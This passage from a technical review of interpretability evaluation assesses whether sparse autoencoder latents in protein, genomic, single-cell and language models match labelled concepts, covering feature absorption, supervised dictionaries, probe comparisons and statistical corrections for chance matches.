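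The published examples came from the bacterium *E. coli*, where the latent closely followed the annotated prophages. *LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the same latent on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The latent worked well in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After smoothing and filtering, its Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for chance) was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and 0.79 for the best specialised tool.

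This is a good result for a single latent, because the classifier had labelled training data and did only slightly better. But because the results varied between genomes, a latent should be scored on a broad sample of cases rather than a few clear examples, with the spread reported as well as the average.

Lindsey and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish viral from bacterial DNA, using the activations of several genome models and of the same models with random weights. For Nucleotide Transformer, the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the labels was 0.951 with trained weights and 0.583 with random ones. For GENERanno, it was 0.979 and 0.418. A latent could therefore match this kind of label moderately well even if the network had learned nothing.

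*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* makes a broader comparison between Evo 2's SAE latents and its raw activations, using annotations of the human genome. The latents were more interpretable in 42 of 55 evaluations. As with ESM-2, this comparison can't separate the effect of what the SAE learned from the effect of having more units to choose from.

Single-cell models, a harder case, take in lists of the genes active in a cell. Biologists want to know whether these models learn which genes control others. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. He checked whether the 20 genes that most activate each latent overlapped with a known gene set more than expected by chance. About 52% of Geneformer's latents and 31% of scGPT's matched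 at least one set.

This test is much easier to pass than an F1 threshold. A statistically significant overlap shows that the latent is related to the gene set, but the latent may miss most of the set's genes and be active on many others. In Geneformer, the share of matching latents was highest in the first layer (59%), where the model has done little computation, so much of the match may come from the learned embeddings of individual genes. Re-randomising the later layers while keeping the embeddings would show how much of the match comes from the embeddings.

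Kendiukhov then used experiments in which researchers had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppressing a gene changed at least one latent for 92 of the 100 genes tested. Of these, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. The changed latents corresponded to the factor's known target genes in only 3 of these 48 cases. If each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, chance alone would produce two or three such results.

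Kendiukhov concludes that the model itself does not represent which genes control which, because an SAE trained on cells from more tissues did little better (5 of 48). This is plausible but not established, since both results come from SAEs of the same design. A linear probe on the full activations would test more directly what the model represents. The evidence is also limited because suppressing a gene changed only 2.5 latents on average and the database of known targets is incomplete. The experiment does show that latents can match gene sets well without tracking which genes control which.

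### Clinical concepts and a random dictionary

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) includes the control that the protein and genome comparisons need. It uses an SAE with 65,536 latents on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to predict clinical trial outcomes. Shen checked the latents against the Chia corpus, in which experts labelled the eligibility criteria of 1,000 trials with attributes such as pregnancy, allergy and alcohol abuse.

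For each of 167 attributes, Shen chose the best latent on half the trials and measured its F1 on the other half. He did the same for the model's neurons and for a random dictionary, which has as many units as the SAE but uses random directions like those of Cunningham and colleagues.

Shen also had a language model name the units that helped predict whether a trial would be completed, and tested the names with a form of detection. The harder version of the test included passages where the unit was weakly active.

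| | SAE latents | Random dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 65,536 | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| Attributes detected with F1 above 0.5 | 58 of 167 | 19 of 167 | 5 of 167 |
| Names that pass the standard test | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| Names that pass the harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |

The untrained random dictionary detected nearly four times as many attributes as the neurons. The SAE detected twelve times as many as the neurons but three times as many as the random dictionary, so a study that compared it only with neurons would have overstated the benefit of training. The threefold advantage is still large and is clear evidence that the SAE's training helped.

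In the naming tests, the gap between SAE latents and random directions depended on which passages the test included. The standard test used only the passages with the strongest activity, and SAE latents passed it about twice as often as random directions. When the test also included passages with weak activity, SAE latents passed about six times as often. Apparently, a name can fit a random direction's strongest activity but not the rest of its activity.

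Predictive accuracy was much less informative. For trial completion, a classifier based on SAE latents was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than one based on neurons, but only about as accurate as one based on the random dictionary. A large set of random directions can preserve the information needed for a prediction even if few of them match a concept. Good performance on a practical task is therefore weak evidence that individual latents match concepts.

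Shen's control randomises the dictionary but keeps the trained language model, so it does not test whether detecting the attributes depends on the model's training. Eligibility criteria usually mention pregnancy with the word "pregnant" or "pregnancy", and a single-token latent from an untrained network might detect this attribute just as well. Repeating the test on a network with shuffled weights, as Simon and Zou did for proteins, would show how many of the 58 attributes require more than recognising a word.

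### When a latent matches no label

The main objection to all these tests is that a latent without a match may still represent something real. Unmatched latents are common. In the protein model, fewer than 20% of latents match a Swiss-Prot concept, and Swiss-Prot covers only part of biology. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main catalogue of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying a motif takes a lot of laboratory work.

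Gaps in the labels also lower the scores of good latents. Suppose that a latent is active on every true case of a concept and nowhere else, but the database records only a share c of those cases. The latent's recall is then 1, its measured precision is c, and its measured F1 is

F1 = 2c / (1 + c)

If the database has half the cases, this perfect latent scores 0.67. If it has a quarter, the latent scores 0.40, which falls below the usual threshold of 0.5.

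In two examples from Simon and Zou, an apparent false positive was probably a gap in the labels. One latent was active on a particular amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had this motif in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the remaining protein also contains a Nudix motif. InterPro also confirmed a domain that Swiss-Prot was missing in a protein that activated a second latent.

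The Evo 2 prophage latent is a similar case. In *E. coli*, it was also active on parts of the CRISPR system, where bacteria store short pieces of DNA from viruses that have infected them. These pieces are not prophages, so a comparison with prophage labels would count the activations as errors. But the pieces do come from viruses, which suggests the latent represents something broader than prophages.

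Such examples don't show how often an apparent error is really a missing label. Lindsey and colleagues provide one estimate, for classifiers and not SAE latents. They found 305 regions that had no prophage label but that at least two of their classifiers flagged as viral. After reviewing all 305 by hand, they judged 22 likely to be viral and 92 possibly viral. The other 191 had only weak signs of a virus or were probably something else, often other kinds of mobile DNA that resemble prophages. Missing labels therefore explained only a minority of the apparent errors.

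Researchers can estimate this rate for a latent by having experts review its unlabelled activations. These should be mixed with random unlabelled cases, and the experts shouldn't know which are which, because almost anything can look meaningful to someone who expects it to be. Klotz and colleagues checked their image edits this way. Reviewers rejected 21% of the bird pairs that an automatic check had flagged and 11% of the others, without knowing which had been flagged. For a latent, the difference between the two rates would show how much better its activity is than random selection.

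These cases concern latents that mostly match a label but sometimes activate where it is missing. There is less evidence about latents that match no label at all. Simon and Zou describe one that activates on a coiled structure called a hexapeptide beta helix, which biologists recognise but Swiss-Prot doesn't label. Another belongs to a group with no Swiss-Prot match, but written descriptions identify most of the proteins that activate it as one type of enzyme. Simon and Zou used its position in these proteins to propose new binding sites, which still need to be verified. Both latents represent something biologists already knew about, which confirms that a latent can lack a match because the database is incomplete.

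Other studies have got as far as proposing hypotheses. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) suggest that protein latents that predict a property but have no known function may reflect unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found latents associated with heat resistance in small antibodies. Some were active on amino acids already known to stabilise the protein, and others pointed to new candidates. An experimenter could mutate those amino acids and measure the effect.

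Indirect evidence that unmatched latents are meaningful can be very weak. Kendiukhov found that at least 95% of unmatched latents in Geneformer tend to be active together with latents that match a gene set. But he sorted nearly all latents in each layer into only 6 to 12 groups, so almost any latent would share a group with a matched one. He acknowledges this and concludes only that most unmatched latents are not random noise.

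### Using SAEs to find unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues see this kind of search as the main strength of SAEs, and they also explain why SAEs do less well when the concept is given in advance. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on the network's activations. This is expected, because the latents are computed from the activations and can't contain more information. But an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts without being given one first, which a classifier can't do.

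In one example, researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than alternatives such as topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

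The concepts discovered this way are usually familiar. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have said in advance that it would answer the question. For example, people know what surprise is but may not know that it affects clicks. A protein motif that no biologist has described is unknown in a stronger sense, and perhaps no expert can label it.

For familiar concepts, Peng and colleagues propose a check that doesn't depend on the SAE. Once a latent has suggested a concept, people or a language model can label the texts for that concept, and the researcher can test whether the labels predict the outcome. If the latent was unreliable or its description was wrong, the labels probably won't predict it. An SAE with many poor latents can therefore still be useful for discovery, provided that the researcher tests each hypothesis on new data.

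This check validates the hypothesis about headlines, not the latent. A wrong description of a latent can lead to a true hypothesis by accident, and a latent can represent a concept that has no effect on clicks. To show that the latent represents the concept, the researcher has to compare the new labels with the latent's activations and report precision and recall. For a protein motif that nobody has described, those labels would have to come from new experiments.

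## Partial ground truth in language models: spelling, facts and supervised dictionaries

Anyone can check some facts about text by reading it, such as whether "short" starts with S or whether a sentence mentions John twice. Researchers can therefore count exactly how often a latent's activations match these facts.

### The first-letter test

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested sparse autoencoder latents on spelling. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at 80% of the words, found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's, and scored both the probe and the latent on the remaining words.

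No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, although the best L0 varied between letters.

One SAE on layer 3 has a latent that looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most S words but not on "short", which the model can spell and the probe classifies correctly. A different latent, for variants of the word "short", is active instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

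Removing the "short" latent affected the model's answer far more than removing any other. After the researchers subtracted the probe direction from this latent, removing it no longer had a significant effect, so the latent carries the information that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption.

### Why training rewards absorption

Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The word "short" has both features, so its activation is f₁ + f₂. Suppose that 25% of inputs start with S and 5% are the word "short", the frequencies that Chanin and colleagues use in their toy model. Two SAEs can both reconstruct every input exactly:

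| | "Starts with S" latent is active on | Decoder direction of the "short" latent | Latents active on "short" | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | All S words | f₂ | 2 | 0.30 |
| With absorption | All S words except "short" | f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 0.25 |

The second SAE is sparser, so training prefers it, although its "starts with S" latent now has a recall of only 0.80.

Chanin and colleagues prove that intermediate cases follow the same rule. If δ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the total activation of the two latents averages

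p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ the share with only the first. More absorption always lowers this penalty, and the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof lets the decoder direction of the "short" latent grow longer as it absorbs more. If every decoder direction must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the latent has to be more active to compensate. In the example, the average activation is then 0.27 with full absorption, which is still below 0.30.

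In the toy model, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly, but absorption appeared once one feature occurred only together with another. When the strength of the general feature varied, absorption became partial. The general latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when both features were at full strength, and switched off when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75.

### Why a plausible description hides the gap

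The "starts with S" latent, like the latent for female names that misses "Lily", looks perfect in its strongest examples, and a test with random inactive tokens rarely reveals the S tokens it misses. If 8% of tokens start with S and the latent misses one in twenty of those, only about 0.4% of the tokens where it is inactive start with S. A random sample of ten inactive tokens would include one of these about 4% of the time.

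Because the first letter of every word is known, a researcher can list all the words that start with S and see which ones the latent misses. The researcher needs this list as well as the average recall because the misses are not spread evenly. A latent with an overall recall of 0.95 can have a recall of 0 on "short". Chanin and colleagues warn that this makes latents unreliable for tracking something like deceptive behaviour, where a monitor has to catch every kind of case.

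### Measuring absorption

Some gaps are harmless results of feature splitting. For example, one SAE has a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", and together they still cover the letter. To allow for splitting, Chanin and colleagues add latents to a small probe as long as each one raises F1 by more than 0.03, and treat all the latents in the probe as the letter's main latents.

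A word is a candidate for absorption if the full probe classifies it correctly but it activates none of the main latents. It counts as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that latent's direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's (a cosine above 0.025). The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

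Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates, and absorption occurred in every SAE the team tested, including some trained on Llama and Qwen models. The true rates are probably higher, because the metric misses cases where a main latent is weakly active or several latents share the absorbed information. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench version covers all layers and partial absorption. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on it.

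An SAE can also have a low absorption rate because it has no real letter latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined ReLU SAEs of this kind, with an L0 below about 50. Their best letter latents were active on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. The absorption rate is therefore only meaningful alongside recall.

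Researchers also use the word "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study when a general latent such as "fruit" replaces the specific latents for apples, bananas and pears. In their model, each specific feature is the general direction plus a component of its own with length α. If k specific features are active and each active latent costs λ, using the general latent alone is cheaper when

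λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For three active features and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75. Here the SAE loses specific concepts, while in the first-letter test it loses part of a general one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of loss, and results about one provide little evidence about the other.

### Supervised dictionaries

The first-letter test checks one concept at a time. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested whether an SAE captures everything a model uses for a whole task. They chose indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had worked out which attention heads solve this task and what information they pass on. Three attributes describe each prompt:

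- IO, the name that occurs once (Mary)
- S, the repeated name (John)
- Pos, which of the two names comes first

Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for each value of each attribute by averaging. For example, the direction for IO = Mary is

u(IO = Mary) = average activation when IO is Mary − average activation over all prompts

This supervised dictionary reconstructs an activation as the overall average plus the three directions that apply to the prompt. Unlike an SAE, it always gives each of those directions a weight of 1.

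Suppose that S is always John, IO is either Mary or Anna, and activations have two dimensions:

| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| Mary first | (5, 3) |
| Mary second | (5, 1) |
| Anna first | (1, 3) |
| Anna second | (1, 1) |

The overall average is (3, 2) and the average for Mary is (5, 2), so the direction for Mary is (2, 0). Similarly, the direction for Anna is (−2, 0) and the direction for "IO comes first" is (0, 1). Adding the directions for Mary and "IO comes first" to the overall average gives (5, 3), exactly the activation for "Mary first". Subtracting (2, 0) and adding (−2, 0) changes Mary to Anna and gives (1, 3), the activation for "Anna first". If the model represented Mary differently in the two positions, the sums would no longer be exact.

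### How SAEs compared with the supervised dictionary

In the first of three tests, Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations at one stage of the computation with their reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name remained. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average activation and the part that the reconstruction had missed. If the reconstruction contains everything relevant, the preference should then disappear. The supervised dictionary and standard SAEs trained only on prompts from this task did well on both versions of the test, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

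In the second test, of control, the researchers changed one attribute by removing one latent and adding another. An edit counted as successful if the model then predicted the same word as when they inserted the activation from a real prompt with the new attribute. Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but the newer Gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. They came closest when the search could choose any latents, rather than only those whose activity best matched the attribute.

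An SAE could pass this test without separating the attributes. With about 100,000 latents, it could have a separate one for every combination of IO, S and Pos, and swapping a single latent would then replace the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. They also froze an SAE's decoder at its random starting values, and its edits worked significantly less well than those of a fully trained SAE. On RAVEL, by contrast, Korznikov and colleagues found that a partly random SAE could match a fully trained one.

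For the third test, interpretability, Makelov and colleagues compared the prompts that activate each latent with sets of prompts defined by the attributes, such as "IO is Mary" or "IO is Mary and comes first". They scored each latent by its best F1 across many candidate sets. Many latents scored above 0.8, including some from SAEs trained on web text. They call this part of the work exploratory.

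The strong results on control come from SAEs trained only on sentences of this one type. They show that newer SAE designs can separate the three attributes when the data contain little else. The SAEs that people use to study language models are trained on all kinds of text, and the general-purpose SAEs in this study did worse than the task-specific ones on both reconstruction and control.

### SAGE: the same tests without a known circuit

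Few tasks have been studied as closely as indirect object identification, and Makelov and colleagues needed a separate SAE for each part of the model they tested. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, tried to remove both obstacles:

1. Define a task and its attributes, and generate pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute.
2. Estimate which connections between attention heads carry that attribute. For each connection, multiply the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer. This approximates the effect of swapping the activations, without a separate run for every connection.
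3. Average over 250 pairs, keep the connections with the largest effects, and check them by replacing their activations with an average.
4. Compute a supervised dictionary for these places from 10,000 prompts.
5. Apply an existing SAE for the residual stream to the output of each selected head, and repeat the reconstruction and control tests.

Step 5 needs a workaround because the SAE was trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream, not the output of one head. Venhoff and colleagues take the latents active on the residual stream, keep those whose decoder directions align best with the head's output, and recalculate their strengths to minimise the error.

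The method assumes that the selected heads represent the attributes as directions, and that a good SAE must have latents for those directions. The recalculated strengths can differ from the SAE's own, so the test evaluates the SAE's decoder directions more than its activations. A poor result may also be due to the workaround. In the method's favour, its results on indirect object identification were similar to those of Makelov and colleagues.

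On that task, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both reconstruction measures, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two general-purpose SAEs for GPT-2 Small did worse, and even 16 changes to their latents usually failed to edit the repeated name or the order of the names.

The second task was to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. Venhoff and colleagues ran it on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on reconstruction, and over 80% of their edits succeeded. For one group of connections in Gemma, the SAEs succeeded in 40% to 50% of cases with 16 changes. With two changes, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases, and one with about 16,000 succeeded in 5%.

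SAGE therefore extends the method to a model with 2 billion parameters and a task whose circuit nobody had mapped. But both tasks use sentences built from templates, and a person still has to list the attributes.

### Whose concepts does the test use?

A supervised dictionary contains the concepts the researcher chose, so an SAE may score lower for dividing the same information differently. For example, an SAE could have latents for the first name, the second name and which of them is repeated. These describe the prompt just as completely as IO, S and Pos. But to change only Pos, from "Mary and John … John" to "John and Mary … John", the experimenter would have to replace all three latents instead of one, so the control test would count this SAE as a failure.

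Makelov and colleagues accept that this is a central limitation but offer several replies. They based their attributes on earlier experiments on how the model solves the task, not on intuition alone. They also check that the dictionary passes the tests before using it to judge an SAE. If an attribute can't be detected linearly in the activations, its directions shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. The control test allows any latents that produce the right edit, and the reconstruction test doesn't require the SAE to use the same attributes. They also tried another set of attributes that could in principle express more, and the resulting directions approximated combinations of the original ones.

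These replies make it likely that IO, S and Pos are a good description of this computation in GPT-2 Small, but they don't show that it is the only good one. An attribute that merely correlates with what the model uses would also get directions above zero. Automating the search for connections, as SAGE does, doesn't help because it only covers the attributes on the researcher's list. The safest conclusion from a failed control test is that the SAE doesn't offer a simple way to edit *these* attributes.

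### A latent can match a concept without being the best tool

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, classifiers built on their latents might outperform ordinary methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page. They compared sparse probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents with five standard methods, including logistic regression on the full activations. Most tests used Gemma-2-9B.

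Picking the best of many SAEs after seeing the test results would favour SAEs unfairly. The researchers therefore used validation data to choose the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test accuracy. SAE probes also gave no average benefit with few examples or with unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse on data unlike the training data.

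An earlier study by Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every token in the prompt instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced such an advantage, but much of it came from comparing these probes with ordinary probes that used only the last token. SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds of probe used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes used all tokens. When the ordinary probes used all tokens too, the figure fell to 8.7%.

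These results concern usefulness, which is different from whether a latent matches a concept. Single latents from the same study show how far the two can diverge:

| What the latent responds to | How well it predicts the label (AUC) | Does it match the labelled concept? |
|---|---|---|
| The English phrase "living room" | 0.99 on English text, 0.64 on French translations | Only in English |
| Full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 for text written by AI | No. In this dataset, AI text more often ended with a full stop |
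| Ungrammatical text | 0.76 for grammaticality | Perhaps better than 0.76 suggests, since about 25% of the labels appeared to be wrong |
| Italian subjects | 0.989 for places in Italy | Apparently, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors" |

The punctuation latent works fairly well on this dataset even though it doesn't match the concept at all. A latent can also match a concept perfectly without improving on a logistic regression that already gets nearly every case right. Changing the data is therefore a more informative test of a match than comparing classifiers. For example, translating "living room" into French showed that the concept was narrower than its label.

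### Google DeepMind's negative results and the reply

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested the probes on datasets and jailbreaks not used in training, expecting that a probe with only a few latents would ignore accidental patterns and transfer better.

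Instead, an ordinary linear probe did best on the new data, with an AUC of 0.999. The best single latents did worse, even after the team trained the SAEs further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more latents were nearly perfect on data like the training set but also did worse than the linear probe on the new data. Part of the reason is that the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the real activations, but only 0.002 lower on data like the training set.

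The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing these results, others' negative findings and known problems such as absorption. But Smith and colleagues did not conclude that SAEs are useless. They had used their SAE to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions, an accidental difference they then removed. Removing it probably helped the linear probe too. They were also unsure what the result implied about SAEs, since the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

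Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that transfer better, because that depends on whether classifiers in general do better with fewer concepts. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. An SAE's latents can be meaningful even if it loses to a linear probe, but a probe finding a concept that no small group of latents captures is evidence that the SAE has no clean latent for that concept.

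Marks thinks a fairer test would let people choose which latents a classifier may use, based on their understanding of the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, in which a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on new data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss from moving to new data, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

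*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of features when there are more features than dimensions. In its toy example, even an SAE trained with the correct labels failed on a new combination, while sparse coding, which searches for the best few features separately for each input, recovered all the features. This suggests a better encoder might help, but it isn't evidence that today's SAEs beat probes on real tasks.

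*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new design that outperformed the available alternatives on SAEBench's sparse probing test, at both layers and both sparsity levels it tried. The design was only marginally better than the other SAEs on the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues. Chanin prefers this larger collection, so an improvement that appears only on the smaller test is weak evidence that a design represents concepts better in general.

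## Ruling out matches that arise by chance

Most tests against labels search a whole dictionary for the latent that best matches a concept. With enough latents, one will match almost any label by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the matching score of an untrained SAE.

### How good the best random latent looks

Suppose a latent has nothing to do with a label. Its AUC is 0.5 on average, but in a sample with n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples it varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

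s = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋))

This follows from writing the AUC as U / (n₊n₋), as *SeqMaestro* (2026) does to test features of DNA and RNA sequences. U is the Mann–Whitney statistic, the number of positive–negative pairs in which the positive example has the higher activation, with ties counting as half. The best of m independent latents then has an AUC of about

0.5 + z_m · s

where z_m is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly and stays below √(2 ln m). For 65,536 latents it is about 4.3. With 50 examples of each kind, s is 0.058, so the best latent reaches 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.058, or about 0.75. With 5,000 of each, it reaches only about 0.525.

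| Latents searched | 50 of each | 500 of each | 5,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.519 |
| 65,536 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.525 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.528 |

Adding examples reduces the scores of chance matches much more than shrinking the dictionary does. Using 100 times as many examples cuts the margin by which the best chance match exceeds 0.5 to a tenth of its size, while using a thousandth as many latents cuts it by only about a third.

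Real latents are correlated, which lowers the best score expected by chance. If 65,536 latents behaved like 1,000 independent ones, that score would be 0.69 instead of 0.75. Correlated examples raise it. Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, so 5,000 tokens from 50 documents may provide little more evidence than 50 independent examples. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic identity, uses 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of personas in one type of test, and calculates significance from the 12 pairs rather than the 240 questions.

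Rarely active latents also change the calculation, because their activations are tied at zero on most examples. If a latent is active on a share a of the examples, s is multiplied by about √(1 − (1 − a)³), which is roughly one half for a = 0.1. With very few activations the normal approximation fails, and counting cases is better. If 50 of 100 examples are positive, a latent that is active on 10 of the 100 can have an AUC of at most 0.60, which it reaches when all 10 are positive. The chance of this is 0.06%, so about 39 of 65,536 such latents would reach 0.60 by chance.

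All 39 would also have perfect precision. A latent active on only three examples has a 12% chance of perfect precision, although its AUC would be just 0.53. Precision therefore needs its own chance calculation. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) compares the number of positive sequences that activate a latent with the number expected from its total activity. It also ignores latents active in fewer than 5% of the positive sequences.

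### Choose on one split, score on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another. A latent that reached 0.75 by luck will average 0.5 on the new examples. The second score doesn't have to be corrected for the number of latents searched, because only the chosen latent is scored on the second set.

Real matches usually score lower on held-out data too, because the top score in a search tends to be partly due to chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* searched 1,089 locations in a model and therefore reports held-out scores as its main results. In one version, it chose the location using three templates and scored it on the fourth. The same problem affects auto-interpretability rankings, where the top ten latents from one run are rarely the top ten in the next.

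The two sets should not share documents or close relatives. *VFUSE* (2026) uses SAE latents from a protein-design network to predict whether a protein contributes to disease. Its best classifier had an AUC of 0.877 when the proteins were split at random and 0.817 when similar proteins were kept together, although the second figure varied a lot between splits.

A held-out test is also more informative when it includes comparison latents. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected latents whose activity was concentrated in a particular context. On new text, it tested whether each latent affected the model's loss more in that context than elsewhere. The success rate was 0.46 for 600 selected latents and 0.07 for controls that were active equally often. Passing the initial threshold meant little by itself, because 605 to 1,453 latents in each SAE passed it.

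### Permute the labels and repeat the whole search

When there are too few examples to split, researchers can measure luck directly. They shuffle the labels, search the whole dictionary again, and record the best score. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. More shuffles allow a lower one.

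Shuffling the labels accounts for correlated and rare latents automatically, because it leaves the activations unchanged. It works only if the search on shuffled labels repeats every selection step of the real search, including the choice of layer, SAE and threshold. If several examples come from one document, their labels have to be shuffled as a group.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applied the test to the latent with the largest difference in average activation between two groups of prompts. The real difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the labels, the largest difference averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55.

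The largest raw difference often comes from a latent with large activations, so a weaker but more consistent latent may go unnoticed. *SeqMaestro* avoids this by first comparing each latent's score with its own shuffled scores, which turns every score into a p-value. It then takes the lowest p-value in each shuffle. Even 100,000 shuffles take little compute, because the method ranks the activations only once and computes the rest with a matrix multiplication.

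A low p-value shows that the labels are related to something in the dictionary, but it may not justify a claim about every latent that passes. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) points out that the test assumes no candidate is related to the labels. If some are, controlling errors among the others requires further conditions.

### Correct for the number of latents and concepts

A third approach is to calculate a p-value for each latent and adjust for the number of tests. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without this adjustment, a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

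*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after randomising its weights. The researchers tested many directions in its activations for correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Several correlations were significant at the usual 0.05 level, as expected from so many tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m. With 65,536 latents, the p-value limit is 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, which requires an AUC of about 0.78 with 50 examples of each kind. If a study also tries 167 concepts, as Shen's did, the required AUC rises to about 0.83. Holm's version is slightly more lenient. It compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one exceeds its limit. Both methods limit the chance of even one false match to 5%.

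The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among those reported. For a target rate q and m tests, it finds the largest k for which the kth lowest p-value is at most kq/m, and accepts the matches with the k lowest p-values. A researcher who reports 200 matching latents at a rate of 10% should expect up to 20 false matches.

The choice of correction for multiple comparisons depends on how the results will be used. *VFUSE* used Benjamini–Hochberg to screen 12,288 latents. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used Holm's method for 24,576 latents because the researchers planned to interpret each significant one by hand.

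A latent can be statistically significant and still match a concept poorly. With 5,000 examples of each kind, a latent with an AUC of 0.53 passes the Bonferroni correction for 65,536 latents but barely separates the two groups. The correction also leaves in place real effects that training didn't produce. In the BERT demonstration, a classifier trained on the random network's activations predicted sentiment better than chance on new sentences, because those activations still contain information about the words.

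### Compare with a random dictionary

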